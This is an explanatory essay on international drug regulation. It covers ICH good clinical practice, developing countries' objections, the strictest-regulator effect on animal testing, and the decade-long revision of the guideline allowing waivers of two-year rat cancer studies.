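E6, the guideline on good clinical practice, describes the responsibilities of everyone involved in a trial, including the sponsor, the doctors who treat the patients and the ethics committee. It also covers record-keeping and monitoring. ICH members wrote the first version in 1996 for trials whose results companies would submit to regulators. Detailed records and outside checks are valuable in such trials because the company has a financial interest in the outcome and doctors may know little about the medicine's risks.

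The 1996 text also allowed its principles to be applied to other research that might affect people's safety. Universities, hospitals and funders then applied much of the guideline to academic trials, including comparisons of medicines doctors had prescribed for decades. The law encouraged this in some places. The EU's clinical trials regulation of 2014, for example, requires both academic and company sponsors of drug trials to take appropriate account of the ICH guidelines on good clinical practice.

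Academic researchers objected to E6. In *The Lancet* in 2005, Grimes and colleagues called it a "bronze standard", arguing that the ICH parties had written it by informal consensus and with little evidence for its recommendations. In 2016, while the ICH was revising E6, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking for a more thorough rewrite. They complained largely about cost. A monitor might travel to every hospital to compare the trial's data with patients' records, line by line. Staff with small roles had to take courses in good clinical practice, and researchers had to report side effects that doctors had known about for years.

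The cost can also make the results less reliable. In a trial that compares two familiar treatments, patients face little risk beyond that of ordinary care. The bigger danger is often that the trial is too small to detect a modest but important difference. Money spent on checking every entry cannot be used to recruit more patients.

Much of this work went beyond what E6 required. Even the 1996 version let sponsors decide how much monitoring a trial needed, based on its purpose, size and complexity. But a hospital research office may fail an inspection if it asks for too few checks, and it rarely gets into trouble for asking for too many. It has much the same reason to be cautious as a drug company deciding whether to leave out a study, except that somebody else often pays for the office's extra checks.

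The RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments began in British hospitals in March 2020, before the guideline's latest rewrite, and showed that a simpler approach was possible. Staff filled in short forms, and the researchers got much of the rest of their data from existing health records. Within about 100 days they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. This may be harder to repeat in ordinary trials, because a pandemic gives everyone an unusual reason to cooperate.

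The 2016 revision added material to E6 but left the original text in place. It was meant to allow innovative approaches to designing, overseeing and reporting trials, according to *ICH endorses new Working Groups on Clinical Trials*. ICH members soon agreed to a larger "GCP Renovation". They published a draft of the new E6 in May 2023 and adopted the guideline in January 2025 (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH adopts E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practices*). Researchers outside industry had more chance to influence this version because the ICH had committed to consult from the start with those who conduct trials. In Europe, the EMA held a workshop for patients and healthcare professionals in June 2020.

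The new version accepts a good part of the academics' complaint. Under its principles, as summarised in WCG's *Unlocking Success ICH E6R3 BPD Playbook* (2026), trial procedures should be proportionate to the risks, including how far those risks exceed the risks of usual care, and sponsors should avoid burdening participants and investigators unnecessarily. In June 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, ICH members added an annex on a wider range of trials and data sources, including decentralised trials, in which patients can take part partly from home, and pragmatic trials, which test treatments under ordinary conditions of care.

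The full rewrite came twenty years after the *Lancet* article, and it's too early to say whether it will change much in practice. The 1996 text already left room for judgment, but many institutions chose not to use it. A hospital that wants to do less checking now has better wording to cite, but it still has to decide what is proportionate, and an inspector may disagree.

### The objection from countries that did not write the standards

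Before 2015, regulators outside the founding regions could adopt ICH guidelines, and some could comment on drafts or send experts, but they could not vote on the final texts. The DND Working Group, which was concerned with medicines for neglected diseases, complained in *The globalisation of regulatory requirements* of a "creeping privatization" of international regulation. It argued that multinational companies had outgrown the control of individual states, while the WHO was giving less attention to binding rules of its own. It said that trade associations and the regulators of rich countries had filled the gap, and that developing countries had no part in the process.

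The objection was also about cost. Many poorer countries make and depend on generic medicines, and Berman describes a concern that the cost of meeting ICH quality guidelines could drive local manufacturers out of business. If that leaves patients without an essential medicine, a small improvement in quality may do more harm than good. The best balance of risk and benefit can therefore differ between rich and poor countries.

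A country could write a less demanding version for its own market, but Berman gives several reasons why this is difficult. Exporters have to meet the ICH standard anyway, and some regulators lack the staff to adapt the guidelines. Openly setting a lower standard for poorer patients also raises ethical problems. Tanzania instead formally adopted international standards but did not enforce them on local producers. This protects local factories, but patients and foreign buyers can no longer tell from the official rules what standard a medicine meets.

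India took the dispute to the WHO before the reform. *India blocks further Expansion of the ICH Harmonisation* reports that India, with support from some patient groups, opposed the WHO's continued involvement in the ICH. India suspected that the guidelines helped the largest companies keep out cheaper competitors. Two health groups, Medicus Mundi and the People's Health Movement, argued that many of the standards raised costs without improving quality. The article, from a pharmaceutical manufacturing publication, rejects this and calls for proof. It adds that Indian officials had certified factories that European and American inspectors found deficient.

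Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Bad inspections in India are a reason to enforce standards better, but they don't show that the standards are set at the right level. The critics needed to identify particular requirements that cost a lot and achieved little.

The ICH responded to the complaint about exclusion mainly by opening its membership in 2015. India's regulator became an observer in 2016, according to *ICH Adds 14 New Observers, Adopts New Guidelines at Lisbon Meeting* (Brennan, 2016), but was not among the members in the 2024 survey. China, Brazil and others joined and can now vote and send experts to working groups, so the change does address the complaint, at least for future guidelines.

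It does less about existing guidelines or the cost of following them. Mike Ward, who has represented both Canada's regulator and the WHO at the ICH, writes in the anniversary publication that poorer countries will need continued help to strengthen their regulatory systems. A country that thinks Q1, Q7 or E6 is too demanding must implement that guideline before it can join the ICH and vote on a revision.

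## Why companies test to the strictest regulator's standard

Because the FDA's guidance isn't binding, the agency can let a sponsor leave out a study that an ICH guideline recommends. But if the sponsor also has to satisfy regulators in Europe and Japan, and one of them wants the study, the sponsor still has to run it. Under this strictest-regulator effect, a company that sells in several markets runs every test that any one of their regulators demands.

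Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, who represented industry in the ICH working group that revised S1B, describe the effect on companies in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (2024). Since the revision, a sponsor can submit a weight-of-evidence assessment, a reasoned judgment from all the existing data on whether a two-year rat study would add anything. The ICH has no central office to review these assessments, so the sponsor has to ask each regulator separately. According to Vahle and colleagues, "it would only take one" regulator to call the study necessary for the sponsor to have to conduct it. Their employers would like to run fewer rat studies and so have a reason to stress this obstacle, but the obstacle exists because each regulator controls its own market.

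Companies generally seek their first approvals in the United States, Europe and Japan, and use those regulators' answers to guess what other countries will want. A typical company therefore needs at least three regulators to agree.

### The chance that every regulator agrees

Suppose a sponsor asks *n* regulators for a waiver and each accepts independently with probability *p*. The chance that all of them accept is *p*ⁿ, which falls quickly as *n* grows. The values of *p* in the table are illustrative.

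| Chance that each regulator accepts | All of three accept | All of five accept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% |

If each of five regulators has an 80% chance of accepting a waiver, the sponsor will probably still have to run the study. Reform by a single regulator doesn't help much. If one of three regulators promised to accept every waiver while the others stayed at 80%, the sponsor's chance of avoiding the study would rise only from 51% to 64%. When regulators differ, the strictest one matters most. With two regulators at 95% and one at 50%, the sponsor has a 45% chance of avoiding the study, and making the two lenient regulators certain to accept would raise it only to 50%.

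Regulators don't really decide independently. They read the same data, follow the same guideline and often talk to each other. In a survey of vaccine regulators, *Integrating 3Rs approaches in WHO guidelines for the batch release testing*, 8 of 13 shared decisions on batch testing with other countries in their region. One simple way to add correlation is to suppose that all the regulators reach the same decision in a fraction *c* of cases and decide independently in the rest. Then

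chance that all accept = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

If *c* is one half and *p* is 80%, the chance is 66% with three regulators and 56% with five. With perfect correlation, it is 80% for any number of regulators. Correlation can remove the penalty for asking many regulators, but it can't raise the chance above the strictest regulator's.

The available evidence suggests that regulators' decisions are strongly correlated. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial run in which regulators unanimously accepted 12 of the 31 waivers that sponsors proposed and unanimously rejected 7. If three regulators had decided independently and all accepted that often, they would have all rejected only about 2% of the waivers, not 23%.

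Sponsors can try to make regulators' answers more likely to agree. Vahle and colleagues suggest telling each regulator which others have received the assessment and how they responded. This helps if the first answer is favourable, but it can also spread a refusal. Even a single regulator may give more than one answer, because different reviewers can assess the same medicine, at the same dose, for different groups of patients. Vahle and colleagues want each agency to have a central expert group to prevent this.

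### What a late refusal costs

A sponsor that leaves the study out also risks a regulator changing its mind, or a regulator it never asked demanding the study when the application arrives. Thyagarajan, a product manager at the laboratory-animal supplier Taconic Biosciences, puts the cost of one long-term rodent study at more than $2 million. A delay can cost far more. In *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025) used the sales of 645 medicines launched since 2000 to estimate that each day of delay costs about $800,000 in sales. Older estimates of $4–5 million a day date from 1993 and describe the best-selling drugs of that era.

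For illustration, suppose that half of those sales are profit and that a late refusal holds up the medicine for two years in the market of the regulator that refused. A two-year delay everywhere would then cost $292 million. If each regulator accepts the omission with probability *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × $292 million, however the regulators divide the world market between them. The sponsor saves the $2 million only if all of them accept. Leaving the study out therefore pays when

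*p*ⁿ × $2 million > (1 − *p*) × $292 million

With three regulators, *p* has to be above about 99.3%. Even if a day's sales were worth only $500,000, the sponsor would need to be almost 99% sure that each regulator would grant a waiver. Running the study can therefore be the right choice even when the sponsor fully expects a waiver.

An early refusal does much less harm, because the sponsor still has time to run the study. But the study can take up to four years from planning to final report. The sponsor usually has to book laboratory space at least a year ahead, dosing takes two years, and examining the tissue, analysing the results and writing the report can take another year or more. The most important evidence for a waiver comes from a six-month rat study that sponsors typically run fairly late in development. If the phase 3 trials are short, the sponsor may not have time to wait for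 every regulator's answer and then run the two-year study should one of them refuse the waiver.

Vahle and colleagues report that industry representatives suggested a review period of three to four months. If a cautious sponsor can't predict the answer, it will start the rat study while regulators are still deciding, and a waiver that arrives after dosing has begun saves much less.

The calculation leaves out the risk of a false alarm, which is a good reason to avoid the study. In 1998, rats given Eli Lilly's osteoporosis medicine Forteo developed bone tumours, and the company's clinical trials stopped. Lilly then ran long studies in monkeys, which indicated that the risk was specific to rodents, whose skeletons keep growing throughout life. The medicine reached the American market in 2002 with restrictions on who could take it and for how long. Its label warnings were not relaxed until 2020,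 after studies of patients had found no sign of the same risk. A sponsor that fears a result like this will try harder to get a waiver than it would just to save $2 million.

### Adding a test and removing one

The tests a global sponsor runs are the union of the lists that its regulators demand. If regulators A, B and C demand the sets of tests *T*ₐ, *T*ᵦ and *T*꜀, the sponsor runs

*T*ₐ ∪ *T*ᵦ ∪ *T*꜀

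Any one regulator can add a test to the combined set that companies run for all markets, but a test leaves that set only when every regulator that requires it stops doing so. A regulator with a small market has less power to add tests, because a sponsor may decide that the country isn't worth entering if the extra requirement is expensive.

The waiver procedure increases the imbalance. A sponsor can run the two-year rat study without asking anyone whether it is necessary, but one that wants to omit it has to write a detailed scientific case and persuade each regulator.

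The history of the innocuity test, a safety check on batches of vaccines and other biological products, shows the same imbalance outside the ICH. A laboratory injects the product into mice or guinea pigs, and the batch passes if none falls ill, dies or shows a relevant change in weight within seven days. The test dates from the early 1900s, and critics have long said it is unspecific and hard to reproduce. *Removal of the innocuity test from The International Pharmacopoeia and WHO recommendations* (Lei, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) reports that the United States dropped its general requirement in 2015. In 2018 the WHO's experts recommended ending the test, and Europe's decision to delete it took effect in January 2019. In 2020, China, Japan and Russia still required it.

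In 2021, 57% of the manufacturers who answered a survey were still running the test, although 80% knew that the WHO had dropped it. The survey appears in *Integrating 3Rs approaches in WHO guidelines for the batch release testing* (Lilley, Coppens and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper to the survey of regulators. It also found that 66% of manufacturers ran only animal tests, because every regulator would accept them, while 32% used non-animal tests wherever regulators allowed it. There were only 30 responses, 21 of them from the Asia-Pacific region, so these percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

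Strict regulators are only part of the reason manufacturers kept the test. The American rule of 2015 did not apply automatically to products already on sale, so manufacturers had to file an application for each licence before they could stop testing. Some may have continued simply to avoid the paperwork.

A vaccine manufacturer can test one batch in animals for Japan and another without animals for Europe. A sponsor can't divide a two-year rat study this way. Once it has run the study for one regulator, it has spent the money and used the animals, and it normally has to show the results to the other regulators too. We would therefore probably overestimate how much a sponsor could save from a partial waiver of the rat study if we judged by the 32% of manufacturers who varied their batch tests.

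### What builds up around a standard test

Even if all the regulators were willing to change, an old test would still have practical advantages over a new one. Laboratories have decades of experience with the two-year rat study, which makes each new study easier to run and interpret. Contract laboratories, which run studies for sponsors, plan their schedules around it. Each study uses 500 to 700 rats, and pathologists examine more than 40 tissues from each rat, or at least 20,000 tissue samples. Few organisations could do this work without permanent staff and facilities.

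Laboratories also keep records of tumours in untreated rats. Rats often develop tumours without any drug, so pathologists use these records to judge whether the drug caused a few extra tumours in the treated animals. *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens* compares two-year studies with longer ones and lists these records as one advantage of the two-year design. Any new design, whether cheaper or more demanding, would need time to build up its own records, which makes the existing study harder to replace.

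Records of untreated animals also go out of date. *Scientific Considerations for Evaluating Cancer Bioassays Conducted by the Ramazzini Institute* examined untreated groups of rats at an Italian laboratory. The rate of lymphoma or leukaemia was above 10% in 3 of 43 groups in studies published in 1988–1989, and in 18 of 22 groups in studies from 2002–2006. Inbreeding is one possible explanation. The most relevant records come from the same laboratory and animal supplier within two or three years of the study. The need for recent records makes a new test harder to introduce, but it could also speed up the old one's decline. If sponsors ran far fewer rat studies, laboratories would have fewer recent records, and the remaining studies would be harder to interpret.

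Regulators have invested in the test too. A specialist FDA committee reviews the proposed design and doses of a cancer study before it starts, so a sponsor can find out early whether the agency will accept its plan. Other regions have no similar process. In 2024, Vahle and colleagues were still asking agencies to set up expert groups and predictable timetables for weight-of-evidence assessments.

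The laboratory work behind a waiver is also less standardised. Companies screen a medicine against proteins other than its intended target, partly to see whether it might promote cancer in an unexpected way. One common early panel covers 44 proteins, but only two are nuclear receptors and none are kinases, although both families include proteins linked to cancer. Later screens can be broader, but companies choose different ones. Missing information on unintended targets weakened several of the assessments in the trial run.

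Product labels also give companies a reason to keep running the old rodent cancer studies. Labels for conventional medicines normally report the results of these studies. Labels for biotechnology medicines that relied on a weight-of-evidence assessment vary widely, and some state only that nobody assessed the cancer risk, which companies don't want doctors to read.

Some of the accumulated knowledge would still be useful if the test changed. Japanese industry scientists have catalogued the tumours that 28 classes of medicine cause in 16 organs of the rat, along with the tissue changes that come before them. Companies gathered this knowledge largely to explain bad results from two-year studies, but a sponsor can also use it to argue that a new study is unnecessary.

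### How hard is it for one regulator to change course?

In *Global harmonization through public-private partnership* (2012), the legal scholar Dagron makes the stronger claim that it has become "extremely difficult" for national regulators to change their approval criteria unilaterally. Her paper opens with Mediator, a diabetes drug that French patients also took to suppress their appetite. France banned it in 2009, and the French drug agency later estimated that side effects had killed roughly 500 to 2,000 patients over 30 years. Politicians promised stricter approval criteria, and Dagron asks whether France could still make that decision on its own.

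Most of Dagron's evidence shows that companies are under pressure to follow the guidelines. The EMA describes its scientific guidelines as soft law with a "quasi-binding character", and courts have cited ICH guidelines as evidence of the state of the art. But she doesn't describe a regulator that tried to change its criteria and failed. In France's case, EU law was also a more direct obstacle than the ICH. The European Commission decides whether to approve diabetes medicines with new active substances, through the EU's central procedure, so France couldn't have set its own approval criteria for them even if the ICH had never existed.

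The claim is weakest for stricter requirements, which the French politicians wanted. A regulator with a large market can ask for more, and sponsors will usually comply. For example, the FDA and the EMA asked for more animals in p53 mouse studies without revising S1B.

Regulators have also dropped animal tests without waiting for worldwide agreement. The European Pharmacopoeia, the official collection of quality standards for medicines in Europe, used to include a test for fever-causing contaminants that involved injecting a product into rabbits and taking their temperature. In June 2024 its commission adopted 57 revised texts without the test, although laboratories around the world still used about 400,000 rabbits a year for it, according to the European Pharmacopoeia (2024). Citeline's *EU Pharmacopoeia Meets New Milestone* reports that the general chapter describing the test stopped applying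 in January 2026, along with chapters on tests in guinea pigs and cats.

Another example is biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines. *Global Harmonization of Biosimilar Development by Overcoming Existing Differences* describes how regulators in Europe, the United States, Japan, Australia and Canada all initially asked for animal toxicology studies. Over about a decade, tests in cells gradually replaced these studies. The animal studies were a poor way to compare a biosimilar with the original, partly because animals often mount an immune response to human proteins.

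Dagron also reports a case in which the ICH gave way. In 2006 it withdrew Q1F, its guideline on stability data for hot climates outside the founding regions, because countries there used different storage conditions. It left the matter to the hot-climate regions and the WHO.

These cases show that Dagron's "extremely difficult" is too broad, because a regulator can often change its own criteria without much trouble. But if it relaxes them alone, global sponsors may carry on as before. None of the cases involved one regulator dropping a major ICH safety study while the others kept it, so they don't refute Dagron's claim where it is most plausible.

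### Sponsors that gain from a single waiver

A sponsor that sells in only one country needs only that country's regulator to agree, so it keeps the whole saving. A sponsor that sells there first can also benefit, because it can launch without the rat study and use early sales to pay for the study when it applies elsewhere. If the medicine fails commercially before then, the sponsor may never have to run the study. This matters most to small companies, which may find $2 million hard to raise before they have anything to sell. They also stand to gain most from the waivers the FDA has begun to offer for antibody medicines.

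A waiver from one regulator is most likely to be enough in the United States. Of the 645 medicines that Smith and colleagues studied, 61% launched there first or in several countries at once that included it. Because of those simultaneous launches, an FDA waiver alone would have been enough for a smaller share.

An earlier launch could be worth much more than the study costs. Abraham and Ballinger note that an extra year or more of patent-protected sales could be worth a billion dollars for a best-selling medicine. But a waiver brings the launch forward only if the rat study would have finished after everything else the launch required, and companies normally schedule it to finish sooner.

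A waiver from one regulator was probably more useful when companies launched their medicines in one region after another. An industry executive quoted in The Medicine Maker recalled that Japanese patients used to wait about three years, on average, for medicines already approved in Europe or the United States. With a gap that long, a company could have sold its medicine in America while it ran an extra study for Japan. Companies now more often apply in several regions at once, which gets medicines to patients sooner but means the strictest regulator's demands apply from the start. Harmonisation made simultaneous applications easier, so it probably gave companies more reason to test to the strictest regulator's standard.

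## Revising the two-year rat study, 2012 to 2022

Between 2012 and 2022, ICH members revised S1B, the cancer-testing guideline, so that sponsors could ask regulators to waive the two-year rat study for some medicines. The regulators published status reports during the revision and afterwards described nearly every case they had considered, so outsiders can see what took up most of the ten years.

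### Why people doubted the study

Sponsors run the study for most medicines that patients take for at least six months in total, continuously or on and off. The US National Cancer Institute developed the design in the 1960s, as Vahle and colleagues note. The study can take up to four years and is usually the last nonclinical study a sponsor finishes before applying for approval, according to Bassan, Steigerwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence*.

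Toxicologists doubted the results mainly because rats can develop tumours for reasons that don't apply to people. The bone tumours that stopped the trials of Forteo are one example. Another involves omeprazole, a common medicine for stomach acid. It and related medicines raise the level of gastrin, a hormone that makes certain stomach cells in rats multiply and form tumours. Doctors who monitored long-term patients did not find the same changes. These medicines first carried prominent label warnings about the rat tumours, and people can now buy some without a prescription.

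Toxicologists recognise some of these mechanisms because they recur so often. A medicine that makes a rat's liver produce more enzymes can lead to liver and thyroid tumours. A medicine that forms crystals in the urine can irritate the bladder until tumours grow there.

The study can also miss a danger. Medicines that broadly suppress the immune system can raise people's risk of cancer, but rodent studies predict this poorly. Bourcier and colleagues describe a compound for rheumatoid arthritis that caused no tumours in rats, although doctors had reported tumours in patients taking related medicines.

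Regulators may interpret the same results differently. The 1997 guideline harmonised which studies to run, but *The ICHS1 Regulatory Testing Paradigm of Carcinogenicity in rats* (van der Laan, Bourcier and colleagues, 2019) points out that no international standard exists for interpreting them. In one study of an antiviral medicine, treated female rats had significantly more thyroid tumours than untreated ones. Some regulators considered the result positive because it passed a preset statistical threshold. Others considered it negative because the tumour rate was within the usual range for untreated rats and the thyroid showed no related changes. They generally agreed that the medicine probably had not caused the tumours, but a formally positive result can still affect the product's label, especially in the United States.

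### What the companies' old studies showed

These doubts predated 2012. According to the FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Proposed Change to Rodent Carcinogenicity Testing of Pharmaceuticals* (2013), negotiators in the 1990s debated whether lifetime rodent studies were relevant to people, but kept the basic strategy because they had no alternative.

The alternative came from the companies' own archives. Scientists at one American company looked back at 60 compounds and compared the results of shorter rat studies with those of the two-year studies. If the shorter study showed no abnormal cell growth in any organ, the longer one often found no tumours. Thirteen companies then pooled their results on 182 compounds and looked for three warning signs:

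- tissue changes in the longer-term toxicity study in rats, usually six months, that can come before cancer
- signs that the compound disturbs hormones
- a positive result in tests for damage to genes

The two-year study found no tumours for 82% of the compounds that had none of these signs. The analysts questioned whether the tumours found for the other 18% were relevant to people.

Most rat studies find no tumours, so the 82% is less impressive than it sounds. In the later prospective study, sponsors read 31 of 45 rat studies (69%) as negative. If the older compounds were similar, the absence of warning signs reduced the chance of a tumour from about 31% to 18%. That reduction is useful, but hardly enough for a regulator to drop a cancer test. The argument also depended heavily on the claim that the unpredicted tumours were not relevant to humans, which the analysts judged after seeing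 the results. The rule applied to only 30–40% of compounds.

Regulators did their own analyses, and the European delegation found that most compounds that caused tumours did so through their intended effect on the body. Knowing what a medicine is designed to do could therefore reveal some risks that the three warning signs missed. A later analysis of 289 medicines combined this knowledge with tissue findings. It reported success rates of 92% in predicting which medicines would not cause tumours in rats and 98% in predicting which would.

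### A trial run with the results hidden

People who analyse old studies already know the results and can adjust their criteria to fit them. Old studies also can't show whether regulators in different countries would make the same decision from the same file. ICH members therefore set up a prospective study, in which sponsors had to predict the outcomes of rat studies that were still planned or under way.

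A sponsor first wrote an assessment of all the evidence on its compound. In it, the sponsor predicted which tumours, if any, the rats would develop and said whether the two-year study would add anything useful. The sponsor could not use interim results from the rats. At first, it could write the assessment up to 18 months after dosing began. From June 2016 the limit was 14 months, to reduce the risk of bias.

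Each regulator reviewed the assessment separately, without knowing the company, the compound or its regulatory status. An assistant who knew these details could pass questions to the sponsor. The regulators then compared their decisions by teleconference.

Meanwhile, the sponsor ran the rat study as usual. The FDA had announced that regulators would not grant waivers during the trial run and that the assessments would not affect a medicine's development in any region. The regulators interpreted the results without looking at the prediction, and agreed on a single outcome for each study before comparing it with the assessment.

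This was a much harder test than the retrospective analyses, but the sponsors were not fully blinded to the results. They wrote 60% of the assessments between the 13th and 18th months of dosing, when laboratory staff would already have seen any early deaths or large lumps. Regulators excluded one case because its assessment contained interim results. For the rest, regulators had to rely on the sponsors' word that early findings had not influenced them.

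### What the regulators decided and what the rats developed

By the end of 2017, 25 sponsors had submitted 49 assessments. One was the excluded case and three had no final rat report, which left 45 complete cases from 22 sponsors. In the table, "unclear" means that treated rats had more tumours than untreated ones, but the link to the medicine was uncertain. The regulators' column counts a case as low-risk enough to skip the study if at least one regulator agreed with the sponsor that it was.

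| Predicted risk | Sponsors' choice | Regulators' choice | Tumours in rats | No tumours | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause cancer in people, so a rat study adds nothing | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain, so a rat study is useful | 11 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Likely to cause tumours in rats but not in people | 14 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Unlikely to cause tumours in rats or people | 17 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

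The last three columns use the regulators' groupings and their reading of the results. Sponsors were more optimistic and regarded seven of the eight unclear results as negative.

In 31 cases, the sponsor argued that the risk to people was too low to justify a rat study. At least one regulator agreed in 24 of these cases, and all the regulators agreed in 12. Bourcier and colleagues conclude that sponsors could have avoided 12 of the 45 rat studies, or about 27%. In another case, everyone agreed that the study was pointless because the medicine was likely to cause cancer in people. Including that study would raise the share to 29%.

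The 27% may be too high for medicines in general. Sponsors chose which compounds to submit, and regulators had told them that submissions arguing for skipping the study were especially valuable. According to a status report published by PMDA, Japan's medicines agency, the first 25 submissions equalled about a third of the number of rat study plans that the FDA's cancer committee received in the same period. If none of the other compounds had qualified, the share would have been about 9%.

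The 27% figure may also be too low, because many assessments lacked basic information, such as what the body turns the medicine into or which other proteins it affects. Sponsors had little reason to pay to fill these gaps, since they had to run the rat study anyway. A sponsor seeking a real waiver can do extra experiments and answer the regulators' objections. Van der Laan and Manuppello (2024), in *Reducing animal use in carcinogenicity testing*, also hope that newer methods, such as tests of how a medicine changes gene activity, will raise the share. Van der Laan chaired the work for the regulators, and Manuppello works for an American group that promotes alternatives to animal testing.

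The regulators may have agreed slightly less often than the counts suggest. At the start, they recorded a single category for each case even when they had not all agreed on it. They recorded eight cases this way, including two of the 12 counted as unanimous acceptances and five of the seven counted as unanimous rejections.

### Why regulators disagreed

In 12 cases, regulators disagreed about whether the two-year study was needed. One case involved a medicine that targeted a viral protein with no equivalent in mammals. The six-month rat study had found nothing worrying, and the sponsor had no evidence of damage to genes, hormones or the immune system. Some regulators still wanted the two-year study because no earlier medicine had targeted that protein and the sponsor's information on by-products and unintended effects was incomplete.

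The rats developed no tumours. Regulators who had been willing to skip the study took this as confirmation that it was unnecessary. Those who had wanted it thought the result was valuable because it removed their uncertainty. The same thing happened in several other cases. More tumour-free results would not have settled the disagreement, because both sides could see them as support for their position. They disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept without a rat study.

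In all but one of the cases where any regulator was more cautious than the sponsor, at least two were, and which ones generally varied. The disagreements therefore did not come from one unusually strict agency, and persuading a lone objector would have added only one case to the 12. This is discouraging for sponsors that need every regulator's consent, because they can't concentrate on satisfying the one known to be strictest.

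### The case that everyone got wrong

The 12 unanimous cases are the most important for safety, because under the new approach nobody would have run the rat studies. In seven of these cases the rats had no tumours, in two the results were unclear, and in three the rats developed tumours that both the sponsor and the regulators attributed to the medicine.

Two of the three did not change the regulators' minds. A diabetes medicine caused adrenal tumours, but its sponsor had predicted them and attributed them to a mechanism that would not operate at patients' doses. An insomnia medicine caused leukaemia and a type of thyroid tumour that nobody had predicted, but only at 66 and 72 times the exposure expected in patients.

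Case 122 was more worrying. The sponsor of a medicine for heart muscle disease and irregular heartbeat predicted no tumours in rats or people, and every regulator that reviewed the case agreed. The rats then developed uterine cancer at only about twice the exposure expected in patients.

In the six-month study, the rats' uteruses were much heavier than normal at the doses that later caused the cancers, with abnormal contents and signs of widening under the microscope. Neither the sponsor nor the regulators had recognised this as a risk factor. Bourcier and colleagues now think that heavier reproductive organs may indicate a hormonal disturbance even if the tissue looks normal.

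It is still unclear whether the medicine would have harmed anyone. The sponsor would need further experiments to find out why the tumours grew and whether the same could happen in people. If the waiver had been real, nobody would have known those experiments were needed. One such case in 12 is too little evidence to estimate how often this would happen, since the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 38%.

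Under the revised guideline, sponsors should treat unexplained changes in reproductive organ weight as a possible sign of cancer risk. This rule would have flagged case 122, but regulators drew the rule from that case, so flagging it doesn't show how well the rule works on other compounds. A stricter rule will also produce more false alarms. Vahle and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on these weights alone, because some strains of rat reach the end of their reproductive life during a six-month study.

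The trial run also showed that the retrospective figures had been optimistic. The analysis of 289 medicines had reported a 98% success rate in predicting which ones cause tumours in rats. In the trial run, regulators accepted predictions that 12 compounds would cause tumours, but only four clearly did. For 11 of the 12, at least one expected type of tumour did not appear. Predictions that rats would stay free of tumours were much more accurate, with nine of 12 clearly correct. Skipping the study depends mainly on showing that the risk to people is low, so wrongly predicting which rat organ will be affected often doesn't matter. But these errors do suggest that toxicologists understand how drugs cause tumours in rats less well than they thought.

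### Where the ten years went

| Stage | Dates | Time taken | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and public consultation | 2012 to August 2013 | Under 2 years | Agreement on the design |
| Collecting assessments | August 2013 to December 2017 | 4 years 4 months | Slow submissions |
| Waiting for the last rat studies | December 2017 to December 2020 | 3 years | Length of the studies |
| Drafting, consultation and adoption | January 2021 to August 2022 | 1 year 7 months | ICH procedure |

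However cooperative sponsors were, they could not speed up the results much, because a rat study takes about three years from the first dose to the final report. Even if every sponsor had submitted an assessment just before dosing began in August 2013, the last results would have arrived around 2016. A sponsor that submitted one just before dosing began in December 2017 would have had its report around the end of 2020, when the overall study closed.

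The largest avoidable delay was in collecting the assessments. In 2013 the FDA expected to collect around 50 in about two years, but by September 2015 the regulators had received 25, or about one a month. In January 2016 ICH members extended the collection period by two years, to December 2017, and expected the last rat reports by November 2019, as RAPS reported.

Sponsors were slow to submit assessments because writing one took work and a company that volunteered still had to pay for the rat study. The regulators also needed at least 20 complete cases in which at least one of them had agreed that the study could be skipped. They had 15 by early 2019. They could probably have reached 20 sooner by requiring an assessment with every plan for a rat study, or by offering sponsors something in return.

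The need for agreement took up much of the time at the start and end of the revision. In Europe, consultation on the plan ran from December 2012 to April 2013, according to EMA's *Regulatory notice on changes to core guideline on rodent carcinogenicity testing* (2016). The FDA accepted comments until May 2013. The finished draft came out in May 2021, and ICH members changed it in several places before adopting it in August 2022, according to Eglovitch's *ICH signs off on carcinogenicity testing addendum* (2022). A single regulator would also have had to consult the public, so harmonisation accounts for only part of this time.

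Confidentiality caused a less visible problem. Regulators need a legal agreement before they can share a company's unpublished data with each other. The American, European and Japanese regulators already had such agreements, so they could begin without the others. Canada joined after signing one, and Switzerland joined about a year or more later. Canada assessed 41 of the 49 submissions and Switzerland 23. Industry members of the working group could not see the submissions, which might have come from their competitors, so the regulators had to anonymize the results before the full group could discuss them.

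Nothing suggests that confidentiality delayed the study much, since the three founding regulators could continue in the meantime. It did weaken the results, because fewer regulators judged the early cases and three regulators can agree more easily than five. It also changed how they recorded decisions, because three regulators could settle on one category by majority, but four could split evenly. After Canada joined, they therefore began to report their differences.

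### What sponsors can do since 2022

The revision took the form of an addendum, S1B(R1), which adds a new option to the 1997 text. A sponsor can now submit a weight-of-evidence assessment instead of running the rat study. It has to cover six subjects:

- what is known about the medicine's target in the body
- unintended effects on other targets
- tissue changes in longer animal studies, especially the six-month rat study
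- hormonal effects
- damage to genes
- effects on the immune system

If the evidence shows that a drug is likely or unlikely to cause cancer in people, the two-year study adds nothing, and the sponsor can ask to omit it. If the risk is uncertain, the study is still useful. The sponsor can also try to resolve a particular doubt with a smaller experiment.

The option to skip the study is least helpful for medicines that work in a new way. In the trial run, regulators unanimously agreed to skip it for only two of the 12 compounds with new targets. For one of the two, the sponsor could cite a two-year rat study of a similar compound that it had since abandoned. Evidence from older medicines of the same type helped in many other cases too. The first medicine of a type will therefore often need a rat study, and its results may let later ones avoid it. This reduces the number of studies, but waivers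 still depend partly on results from earlier rat studies.

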